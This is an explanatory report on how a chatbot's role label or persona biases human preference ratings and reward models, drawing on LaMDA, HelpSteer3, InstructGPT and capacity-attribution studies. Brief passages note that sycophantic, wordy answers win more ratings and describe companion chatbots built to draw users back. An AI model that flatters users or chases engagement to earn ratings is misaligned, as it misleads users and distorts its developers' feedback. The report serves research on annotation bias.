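# How raters' knowledge of a chatbot's role or persona biases human preference ratings

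## Preference ratings, role labels and what counts as bias

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of a chatbot's answers is better, or how good each one is, and then adjusting the chatbot to produce more of what those people liked. Raters often have information beyond the answers themselves. Their instructions may describe the chatbot as a customer assistant, or a name and job title may appear at the top of the screen. A role label is anything that tells a rater what role a chatbot has, and it can change an answer's rating even when the text is the same.

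Suppose a schoolchild writes that 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12 and asks a chatbot what went wrong. The chatbot replies that the child added the tops and the bottoms, that 3/4 is the same as 6/8, and that the sum is therefore 7/8. One group of raters sees this reply labelled "study tutor" and gives it 4 out of 7 on average, because they think a tutor should have left the last step to the child. Another group sees it labelled "companion" and gives it 6, because it is quick and correct. If the two-point gap in this invented example is a prejudice, the developer should keep it out of the training data. But if the tutor group noticed something real about what the child needed, removing the gap would discard useful information.

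### From ratings to a trained chatbot

Preference data record which answers raters preferred, or how highly they scored them. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one answer on its own. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites a score from 1 to 5 and a thumbs up or down as examples of single-answer feedback, but says developers mostly train on comparisons. Raters often compare answers on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and developers commonly reduce the result to a win for one side. A win shows only that the rater preferred that answer to the alternative, so the winning answer may still be poor.

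For example, to build *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large open preference dataset, Nvidia researchers took answers from 17 models and paired answers from two different models to each prompt. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently, and the researchers averaged the three judgements that agreed most. This method filters out a careless annotator's judgements, but it would not correct for a belief about the chatbot that all the annotators shared.

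Comparisons and absolute ratings can also disagree. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers collected 1-to-7 scores twice, once with each answer shown alone and once with two answers side by side. The two sets of scores ordered the answers differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers think this happens because annotators attend to different qualities in the two settings. So if an experiment finds that a label shifts single scores by two points, a developer can't infer from that how large the effect would be in pairwise data.

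The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference records are not ground truth, because labelers judge under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable labelers may disagree, and a labeler may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

Asking a person about every answer a chatbot produces during training would be far too slow. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, to predict how highly raters would score an answer. The standard link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

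P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, it predicts that they will choose A 50 times in 100.

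To fit the model, the developer computes a penalty of −ln P for each recorded choice, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The developer adjusts the model to make the total penalty small over many thousands of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. A single reward has no meaning by itself because the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1.

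The chatbot then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the original model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same step for diffusion models, so the method is not limited to chatbots. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

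The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater's beliefs about the chatbot's role. Unless the developer includes the role in the prompt, the fit counts any effect of a role label on a rating as an effect of the text.

### The label effect and its neighbours

The label effect is the change in the rating of an identical answer when only the role label changes. For an answer y and two labels a and b:

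label effect = E[rating of y under label a] − E[rating of y under label b]

E is the expected rating, in practice the average over many raters from the same population. With "study tutor" as a and "companion" as b, the fraction reply has a label effect of 4 − 6 = −2. In pairwise data, the corresponding measure is the change in the probability that raters choose A over B. A label that raises the ratings of both answers by the same amount can leave this probability unchanged.

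Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, also use the term outside chatbot research, for studies that present the same item as machine-made or human-made. If only the label varies, the item cannot explain a difference in the response. They add that a source label puts the item in a category but gives no evidence about the item. Chatbot roles may have a similar effect, since Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that a short video presenting language models as companions made viewers credit them with more mental capacities.

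The label effect is different from the effect of a persona on the text, though the two are easy to confuse. A persona is the character a developer gives a chatbot, and it changes what the chatbot writes whether or not raters are told about it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured the persona's effect in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both personas made the answers more soothing, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The friend persona also agreed more with the user's reading of events (+0.21), while the therapist persona agreed less (−0.10).

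Chi and colleagues then showed a sample of the answers to 94 American adults without revealing which persona had produced each one. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness ratings were 2.73 with no persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Because the participants saw no labels, these ratings contain no label effect as defined here. If the researchers had labeled the answers "friend" and "therapist" and found a gap, they could not have separated the effect of the label from that of the wording. Even without labels, the participants guessed the persona correctly 48% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the text alone can reveal the role.

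A persona can raise a chatbot's ratings through style alone. In *PRISM-X* (2026), every extra 100 characters increased an answer's odds of being ranked best by 15%, and more sycophantic answers also did better. A companion persona that made a chatbot wordy and flattering would therefore get higher ratings, even from raters who never saw the label "companion".

To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label, a study has to vary both. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) did this with 285 American adults in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote each piece of advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same, and then attached a correct source label, a wrong one or none. The text had an effect among participants who saw no label, who rated planner-style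 advice above assistant-style advice on 8 of 10 measures, by as much as 0.60 standard deviations. As for the label effect, the same assistant-style advice scored 0.47 standard deviations higher in overall quality with an expert label than with none, though Kapadia and colleagues treat this figure as descriptive rather than as confirmed causal evidence. Their participants were also survey-takers judging other people's money problems, whereas according to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. An annotator who rates answers all day against a long rulebook may respond to a label less than a survey-taker does, or more if the rulebook often mentions the role.

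Ratings can also differ for reasons unrelated to labels, because raters come from different backgrounds and use scales differently. Among the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), who judged aesthetic quality, average scores ranged from 2.30 for the harshest to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. If the harsh annotators saw "study tutor" and the generous ones saw "companion", their average scores could differ by more than a point even if the labels had no effect. Randomly assigning raters to labels balances these differences on average. Pairwise comparison also helps, since a rater who would give both answers low scores can still say which is better.

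There may be no single label effect to find, because a label effect is always specific to some population of raters. Schoolteachers and teenagers, for example, may well react differently to the word "tutor". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, for preference data in general, pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the method combines their answers.

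### When a label effect is not an error

The raters who gave the tutor's reply 4 out of 7 have a respectable standard to support their score. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) asked four annotators with postgraduate degrees in computing to compare tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes, and worked out with them which qualities mattered most. Correct facts came first, followed by spotting the mistake, and then by leading the pupil step by step with questions or hints. Not revealing the final answer was a separate, lower-ranked requirement. The annotators agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best Bradley–Terry reward model that Petukhova and Kochmar trained with this ordering in mind matched human choices on 74% of test pairs.

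By that standard, the fraction reply earns credit for finding the mistake and loses some for giving the answer, 7/8. This is a matter of role fit, meaning how well an answer does what its stated role requires. But what the role of tutor requires depends on the state of the child. Under the same ordering, giving the solution is better when hints have already failed, so the reply would have been good tutoring if the child had tried three times and was close to tears.

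Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give this idea a formal shape. In their model an answer has no value in general, only a value u(i, y) for a user with intent i, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B, given i) = σ(u(i, A) − u(i, B))

The rater does not see the user's intent and has to guess it from the prompt. A technical question may come from an expert or a beginner, a medical question from a doctor or a patient, and which answer is better can depend on who is asking. Pitis and colleagues connect this ambiguity with the low agreement between annotators on such comparisons, which can be about 65%. They also built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference between the same two answers.

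A role label is context of this kind. A child who opens a study tutor probably wants to learn the method, while a child who mentions homework to a companion chatbot may only want to get it done. A rater who reads "study tutor" and adjusts their guess about what the child wants is reasoning well, and their rating should change as a result.

That suggests a test for telling role fit from bias: would the rating still differ if the user's need were held fixed? An experimenter could tell both groups of raters that the child has an exam tomorrow and wants to be able to do the next sum alone. If the companion group now also gives the reply a 4, the original gap came entirely from different guesses about the child, and there was no bias in it. If the companion group gives it a 5, one point survives that the child's need cannot explain. In symbols, for a fixed need n, the bias is

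E[rating of y under label a, given n] − E[rating of y under label b, given n]

Testing a role label with only one user need is not enough to show that the label doesn't bias ratings. A gap in ratings may disappear for a child who has an exam but reappear for one who understands the method and only wants to check a result.

This test gives debatable results in some cases. A rater who cannot check a drug dose may trust it more when the chatbot is labelled "nurse" than when it is labelled "companion", even though the patient's need is the same. The test counts this difference as bias, although extra trust would be reasonable with a human nurse, since nurses tend to be right about doses. A chatbot's label is a word its developer chose, and it doesn't change whether the dose in the text is correct. If the developer reserves the "nurse" label for a better system, the extra trust is partly justified,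 but the rating then reflects the rater's belief about the system rather than an assessment of the answer.

The other difficult case is a requirement set by someone other than the user. A bank may want its assistant to decline questions about a rival's accounts, even when a customer wants an answer. A rater who marks an answer down for breaking that rule is applying the requirements of the assistant's role, so a comparison has to hold both the rule and the user's need constant before any remaining gap in ratings counts as bias.

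Developers sometimes build a role into the judgement on purpose. The labeling instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. In borderline cases, labelers were to consider which output they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them. Picturing that assistant might help a labeler understand what the user needs, or it might bring in expectations about how assistants ought to sound. Researchers can't tell which happened from a record that holds only a prompt, two answers and a choice.

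## How raters come to know the role, and when they are asked to judge by it

OpenAI's labelers pictured a customer assistant because their instructions mentioned one. Raters can also learn a chatbot's role from what's on the screen, from the chatbot's own words or from its reputation, and developers can hide some of these cues more easily than others. But some developers want raters to judge answers by the chatbot's role, so those raters need to know what it is.

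### Five routes

Of the ways raters learn a chatbot's role, the instruction sheet is the easiest for developers to control, because they write it. In *LaMDA*, a paper on Google's family of dialogue models of the same name, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) gave one group of crowdworkers a definition of the chatbot's role. Other crowdworkers rated hypothetical chats between "A" and "B", with instructions that gave B no role.

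A name or description in the interface is nearly as easy to remove. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* compared "Response 1" with "Response 2" and knew only that the two came from different AI models. But other parts of the screen can still reveal the role after the name or description is removed. In the interface for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers scored each output from 1 to 7 and then answered a list of yes/no questions, including whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

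Raters may also see the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a chatbot how to behave before the conversation starts. The developer can hide it, but then raters can't check whether the answer obeyed it. *PADMÉ* (2026), which collected human comparisons of conversations with AI agents, hides the policy that the agent had to follow until the rater clicks a button. Raters judge one named criterion and ignore everything else, and the instructions say that most pairs don't require the policy. A rater who doesn't open it might mark down a bank's assistant for refusing a question that the bank had told it to refuse. Comparing raters who opened the policy with those who didn't would not measure how seeing it affects ratings, since those who opened it may have been more careful or had harder pairs.

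The chatbot's self-introduction is harder to remove because it is part of the text. One LaMDA chatbot opened with "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" A researcher could cut the greeting, but later replies still refer to people climbing "me", and rewriting them would change the answers under test. Developers can avoid some of these cases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* annotators skipped any task that depended on the assistant's identity, even a request for words that rhyme with its name. Tone still reveals something about the role, as it did for the participants who guessed Chi and colleagues' unlabeled personas more often than chance.

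Public reputation is the only source of raters' knowledge that a developer can't block, because withholding a product's name doesn't erase what raters already believe about chatbots in general. Raters also form impressions as they work. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers chat with their models and choose between two replies at each turn. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Someone who has judged that many replies probably has firm expectations of the chatbot, whatever name appears on the screen.

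### LaMDA as a mountain and a music recommender

Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA two roles and had crowdworkers judge it by those roles. They defined the first chatbot as "It teaches facts about Mount Everest, while pretending to be Mount Everest itself" and the second as "a music recommendation agent". They set up each role by starting the conversation with scripted text. The Everest chatbot got only a greeting, while the music chatbot got a few sample exchanges that also set a brief style.

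"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" compared LaMDA with the same model before it was fine-tuned on examples that people had written or labeled. Both versions received the same two scripted openings, which made four chatbots. One set of crowdworkers chatted with them and produced 600 turns of dialogue. Another set read each reply in its original context and marked whether it was helpful and whether it was role-consistent, with three people judging each reply. All the crowdworkers had the role definitions so that they would know what to expect.

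A helpful reply had to pass two tests. The rater had to consider it useful, and its information had to be correct according to the rater's own search. A role-consistent reply had to look like something that an agent in the role would say. This is separate from whether the chatbot contradicted itself, which the researchers measured elsewhere. Thoppilan and colleagues reported these shares of replies:

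| Chatbot | Helpful | Role-consistent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everest, LaMDA | 65% | 91% |
| Everest, without fine-tuning | 18% | 85% |
| Music, LaMDA | 57% | 89% |
| Music, without fine-tuning | 31% | 84% |

A chatbot can evidently stay in its role and still be of little use. When a user asked the Everest chatbot without fine-tuning how tall it was, it called itself the highest peak on Earth and suggested that the user was not worthy of the details. The reply could well be in character, but it left out the height, which LaMDA gave as over 29,000 feet.

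The role-consistency gaps could be due to chance. If the four chatbots shared the 600 turns equally, each contributed at most about 150 replies, and differences of five or six percentage points are not unusual in samples of that size. The helpfulness gaps, 47 points for Everest and 26 for music, are much too large to be due to chance.

The design supports a comparison between the two versions of the model. Raters had the same definition for both, so a definition that simply made them more generous would have raised both scores and could not explain why LaMDA did better. The searches also limited how much a rater's impression of the role could raise a reply's score. Raters were supposed to mark a reply unhelpful if it contained a broken link or a claim that no known source supported, even if they liked how the chatbot played Mount Everest. LaMDA's Everest chatbot lost marks for unsupported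 claims, which appeared in about 30% of its replies.

Searching constrains raters' judgments less for music. A rater can check that a song exists and that its link works (about 7% of LaMDA's music replies had a broken link), but can't look up whether a Linkin Park track is a good response to "play anything". Those ratings therefore depended more on the rater's opinion, and on any effect the role had on it.

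The label effect is unknown because nobody rated the same replies without the role definition. Without it, LaMDA's Everest chatbot might have scored 50% or 75% instead of 65%, and the results don't show which is more likely. The gap between 65% for Everest and 57% for music also can't be attributed to the roles, because the conversations were about different things.

Leaving out the definition would not have shown whether it biased the raters. One reply says that Edmund Hillary was 33 when he first reached "the top of me". A rater who didn't know about the pretence could take this for a malfunction, and a lower score would then reflect confusion as much as the loss of a favourable bias. The role-consistency question would also be meaningless to raters who had not been given a role. A better comparison would explain the pretence to everyone, then describe the chatbot to half the raters as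 a teacher and to the other half as an entertainer. To test for bias, it would tell both groups that the user wants facts for a school project.

Thoppilan and colleagues used these ratings to evaluate chatbots, not to train them. The crowdworkers gave yes/no judgements on single replies instead of comparing pairs.

### What other raters read about the assistant

Published instructions differ considerably in how much they tell annotators about the chatbot's role. They are useful evidence because they come from the people who produce annotation data rather than from survey participants. However, they show only what annotators read, not how it changed their ratings.

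Anthropic gave its crowdworkers few instructions. It asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. LaMDA's raters were supposed to mark such replies as unhelpful. The crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Sparse instructions don't suggest a particular role to raters, but they probably leave each rater with their own idea of what an AI assistant should be, and nobody recorded those ideas.

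The guidelines for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open dataset, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and forbid raters from judging quality by their personal beliefs. This rule concerns opinions expressed in a reply. It would do little about a rater who thinks assistants should sound formal, because that rater may well see formality simply as good quality.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a generic "Assistant" but is fairly specific about its abilities. Annotators skipped tasks that the models might be unable to do, such as opening a web page, knowing today's date or making an image. To earn full marks for correctness, a reply had to complete the task "within the limits of the assistant's capabilities and intended usage". To apply that standard, annotators need some belief about what the assistant can do and what it is for. The instructions tell them only part of this, so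 they have to fill in the rest themselves.

The same instructions exclude requests for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice. A title such as "nurse" or "financial adviser" could plausibly matter a great deal in these fields, so a developer looking for label effects there would need other data.

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The advice to imagine a customer assistant in borderline cases appears in the published excerpt of the instructions for the final evaluations, so labelers may not have seen it when they made the choices that trained the reward model. However, all the labelers used an interface that included the customer-assistant checkbox.

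Whether a customer-assistant standard biases the ratings depends on whose judgement they are meant to capture. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators stand in for the designers, and places OpenAI's work close to it. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff in choosing labelers. If the designers wanted a good customer assistant, a labeler who applied that standard was doing the job correctly. The ratings could still be biased if the labeler imagined a different customer assistant than the designers did, perhaps a more deferential one.

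Such a phrase could plausibly affect ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from contextual cues. A role label could be one of these cues. In two datasets, they found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. These figures concern inconsistency in general and don't isolate the effect of a label, so they make a label effect more plausible but don't show how large it is.

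### Datasets that put the role first

In some recent datasets, raters read the role first. For *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of replies from chatbots that play characters, with system prompts such as "You are Harry Potter", and from chatbots in more ordinary assistant roles. Trained annotators read the character profile and then the conversation so far before ranking five candidate replies from best to worst. They ranked replies in about 35,000 conversations, which yielded roughly 205,000 preference pairs after filtering. Ding and colleagues combined these pairs with existing datasets to train a reward model.

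The annotators' instructions clearly make the role a criterion. A reply can rank as the worst for forgetting its persona, contradicting the character without a reason in the story, or stopping the conversation. A good reply reveals the character's personality and moves the plot forward. Annotators also penalize wordiness, typically beyond about 80 words, which would work against the advantage that longer answers had in PRISM-X.

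These rules could lead annotators to rank an otherwise good answer low. A reply that tells a child the sum is 7/8 is correct and complete, and an annotator for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could reasonably reward it. An annotator following Ding and colleagues' instructions might rank it low, because a child who has the answer may have nothing more to say. The developer asked for this difference, so the low ranking would reflect how well the reply fits the role as the developer defined it, not whether the child is better off.

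In *Project Omni*, an undated set of labeling instructions, the role also shapes the prompts. Raters read an "AI Personality" description, then chat with the character and choose between two replies to each message. At least one message must fall within the character's expertise, at least two must fall outside it, and at least two must be deliberately tricky. A rater who reads "chef" will therefore ask different questions from one who reads "fitness coach". If the two characters' average ratings differed, the cause could be the label, the replies or the questions.

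The instructions list staying in the described role, style and tone among the good features of a reply, and breaking character among the bad ones. Under these instructions, even grammatical errors can improve a character meant to speak informally, so the same sentence may deserve a higher mark under one description than another. On the preference scale, raters indicate which reply would make them enjoy continuing the conversation. The document names no company, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), citing Business Insider, describes Project Omni as work by Meta with the data-labeling firm Alignerr, aimed at drawing users back. Enjoyment is a sensible measure for that purpose, but a poor stand-in for usefulness if the character is a tutor or a nurse.

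Some role-play preference datasets contain no human judgements. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) introduces RoleplayPref, which also starts from character profiles. But a trained model scored its answers, so the scores are not evidence of how people respond to a profile.

In the human datasets, both replies in a comparison come from the same character, so the profile affects the recorded preference only when it changes which reply looks better to the rater. For instance, a rater who expects a nurse to sound calm might prefer the calmer of two equally accurate replies. Measuring this effect would require some raters to judge the same pairs without the profile. *Project Omni* excludes such raters because its instructions let people reject a task if they cannot understand the character description.

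## How a stated role changes beliefs about what a chatbot can do

A rater who sees a chatbot labelled "nurse" may expect a calm tone, and may also believe that the chatbot knows about drug doses, remembers what the patient said earlier or cares how the patient feels. These beliefs are capacity attributions, judgements that a system can do or feel something. A label that changes them could also change ratings. For instance, a rater who thinks the chatbot understands the subject might assume that a vague answer is sound.

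In *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025) use the term "social misattribution" for giving a speaker a role that requires abilities the speaker lacks. In their human example, a school assigns an entomology teacher to teach music history. He plays the clarinet, sounds confident and stays vague where he has to, so his pupils take him for an expert. Ferrario and colleagues argue that chatbots playing a role invite the same mistake. Their argument is conceptual and concerns roles that emerge gradually in conversation. Researchers need experiments that measure people's beliefs about a chatbot's abilities to find out whether describing its role beforehand has a similar effect.

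### Measuring capacity attribution

Researchers usually list many capacities and ask people how far a system has each one. Chen and colleagues asked how capable large language models are of 40 things, including reasoning, remembering, having intentions and getting hungry, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Forty separate averages would be hard to interpret, and many of the ratings are related. Someone who thinks a chatbot can feel happy, for example, probably also thinks it can feel love. Factor analysis and similar methods group items whose ratings rise and fall together into a few dimensions. The researchers then name each dimension and average the ratings within it.

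*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) introduced the best-known scheme for describing how people perceive minds. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people compared pairs of characters online on one of 18 capacities. The two dimensions are experience, which covers hunger, fear, pain and joy, and agency, which covers self-control, memory, planning and thought. In this scheme, a dog has a lot of experience and little agency, while a robot has moderate agency and little experience.

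Weisman, Dweck and Markman instead use three dimensions: body for physiological sensations, heart for social and emotional abilities, and mind for perception and thinking. These names are approximate. *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of scales for research on people and robots, lists "having intentions" and "doing computations" under body, along with getting hungry. So a low body score for a chatbot doesn't only mean that people think it lacks physiological sensations.

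Researchers haven't settled how many dimensions there are. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022) argues for one. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025), American adults judging infants and children separated social connection, such as love and humour, from negative feelings, such as distress, a split with no obvious precedent in earlier work. The dimensions therefore seem to depend partly on what people are judging. They also depend on the study's design. Gray and colleagues had respondents compare many characters, so their dimensions group capacities that tend to be attributed to the same characters. Chen and colleagues asked about a single kind of system, so their groups consist of beliefs that tend to be held by the same people.

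### Machines, tools and companions

For their first study, in November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited American adults with no computing background and at most a basic knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned 470 of them to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos all lasted less than five minutes, used the same narrator and explained that language models learn from large amounts of text.

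The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, using the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The tool video covered uses such as summarizing text and gave tips on writing clear requests. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you" and ended by calling the models "social and intelligent beings".

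Everyone then rated the 40 capacities. Chen and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the ratings and got three groups, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |

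The companion video raised ratings of language models' cognitive and emotional capacities by the same amount. Before the video, participants already thought that the models could reason and remember fairly well. Even after it, they rated emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale, so most of them had not come to believe that a language model has feelings. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change beliefs about capacities.

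The overall difference of 0.36 depends on how the researchers grouped the items. It averages three categories with equal weight, and the physiological category, where nearly everyone answered 1, lowers it. Chen, Kim and colleagues' *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), an earlier report of the same experiment, sorted the same ratings into body, heart and mind. With that grouping, the companion group averaged 3.37 and the others between 2.80 and 2.90, a gap of about half a point, and the researchers found no reliable sign that the effect differed between categories. The body category included having intentions and a personality as well as hunger and tiredness. The finding that companion framing does not affect ratings of bodily capacities therefore holds under only one of the two groupings.

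Another concern is that participants may simply have repeated what they had just heard. Chen and colleagues had told those who watched a video to answer from their prior experience and from what they had learned in it. To check for repetition, they dropped the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and the effect remained. Participants had evidently inferred more than the video told them, perhaps reasoning that something able to understand people can probably hold beliefs too. The check can't rule out that some participants guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

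Believing that a system has more of a mind did not make people trust it more. The tool group's average trust in the results from language models was 4.77 out of 7 and the companion group's was 4.31, with the other two groups in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video). Capacity attribution is therefore not a general measure of how favourably people see a chatbot. A rater might think that a companion understands them better and still consider a tool's answer more dependable.

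### From belief to reliance

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 new participants to test whether the videos also changed what people did with a chatbot's answers. Participants watched the same videos, or none, and answered eight hard factual questions with two options each. For each question they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete government ban on diving there. Participants also rated ten of the original capacities, five cognitive and five emotional, either before or after the questions.

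The videos again changed participants' beliefs but made no detectable difference to overall reliance, which the researchers measured as how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's. The rates were 76.6% after the companion video, 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video.

Participants agreed with Theta less often when it contradicted itself, especially in the machine group. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for inconsistent ones, while in the machine group it fell from 87% to 57%. That group had just learned that a model picks likely words, which may have made them quicker to notice a contradiction or less willing to excuse it. This extra caution didn't necessarily improve their answers, because Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones.

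Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, two qualities close to helpfulness. These were whether Theta's response offered good justification for its answer, and whether it included information that helped the participant decide, which the researchers called actionability. Contradictions lowered the average rating for justification from 5.42 to 4.20 and for actionability from 5.36 to 4.41. Whether Theta was right had no significant effect on either rating. People who couldn't check the facts seem to have judged the answers by how consistent they were.

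Chen and colleagues' appendix breaks these two ratings down by correctness and consistency but not by video, so the published results don't show whether the companion video made the same answer seem more helpful. The researchers could estimate this from their existing data, because they assigned the videos at random and collected both ratings for every answer.

Participants who rated language models' cognitive abilities higher agreed with Theta more often, while ratings of emotional abilities did not reliably predict agreement. Each extra point on the cognitive rating was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing (a log-odds coefficient of 0.163). This is a correlation, and relying on chatbots may itself lead people to rate the chatbots' abilities higher.

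Even if the correlation were entirely causal, the videos could have changed reliance only slightly by changing cognitive ratings. The companion video raised those ratings by about half a point in the first study. With a coefficient of 0.163, that would raise agreement by roughly one and a half percentage points. Each group's agreement rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so the second study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Its result rules out a large effect on reliance, but a small bias could still matter in a large preference dataset if it ran in the same direction throughout.

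### Thinking and feeling pull in different directions

A companion label could also have little effect on reliance because it changes two beliefs that work against each other. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found some evidence for this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states from 1 to 100. The ratings formed two dimensions, intelligence (average 59) and experience (average 12). In a separate task, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw ChatGPT's choice and could then change their own. The choices shown as ChatGPT's came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control their accuracy.

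Participants switched 58% of the time when ChatGPT's advice contradicted their first choice. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. Those who thought it had more capacity for experience, such as emotion, switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest this may be because they thought an emotional system would be biased or unpredictable. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika were more inclined to think ChatGPT was conscious, but they also took less of its advice.

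If both relationships are causal, a companion label that raises belief in both a chatbot's intelligence and its feelings could have effects that cancel out, leaving reliance on its factual answers roughly unchanged. This is only a possibility, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable link between emotional ratings and reliance, and Colombatto and colleagues did not vary ChatGPT's role. The effects also might not cancel outside factual questions. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion may matter more than intelligence when people want advice about relationships or mental health. A rater who believes a companion has feelings might discount its answer about fractions but value its answer about a bereavement.

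Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but they were no more likely to follow it (−0.10). Preference ratings are also stated opinions. Annotators don't have to act on the answer they prefer, and they usually lose nothing if it is wrong, so a label could affect their ratings even if it had no effect on whether users followed the advice. Chen and colleagues' second study found no overall effect on reliance, but this is weak evidence that labels don't bias ratings.

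### Describing one particular chatbot

Chen and colleagues' videos were about language models in general, and nobody told participants that Theta was a companion or a tool. A role label in an annotation task usually describes the specific chatbot whose answers the rater is judging. It is also much shorter than a video and rarely claims outright that the chatbot cares about anyone. The videos may therefore change beliefs more than a one-word label does. But a label attached to the answer is harder to forget or dismiss as irrelevant.

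Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, came closer to this situation by describing a single chatbot. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and each person chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion they created in Replika. Beforehand, half the participants read that Jackie computes its answers and simulates social functions with no mind or emotion behind them. The other half read that Jackie thinks, and offers meaningful connection based on "deep mind and emotion". Both groups knew that Jackie was a companion, so the experiment varied Jackie's claimed capacities and kept its role the same.

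Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion in two respects. The group that had read about a mind gave higher ratings for connection, meaning a sense of being in step with the chatbot and of mutual care (p = 0.04). The two groups' ratings for whether Jackie could inspire or improve a person did not differ reliably. Both groups were sceptical, with average connection ratings below the middle of the scale.

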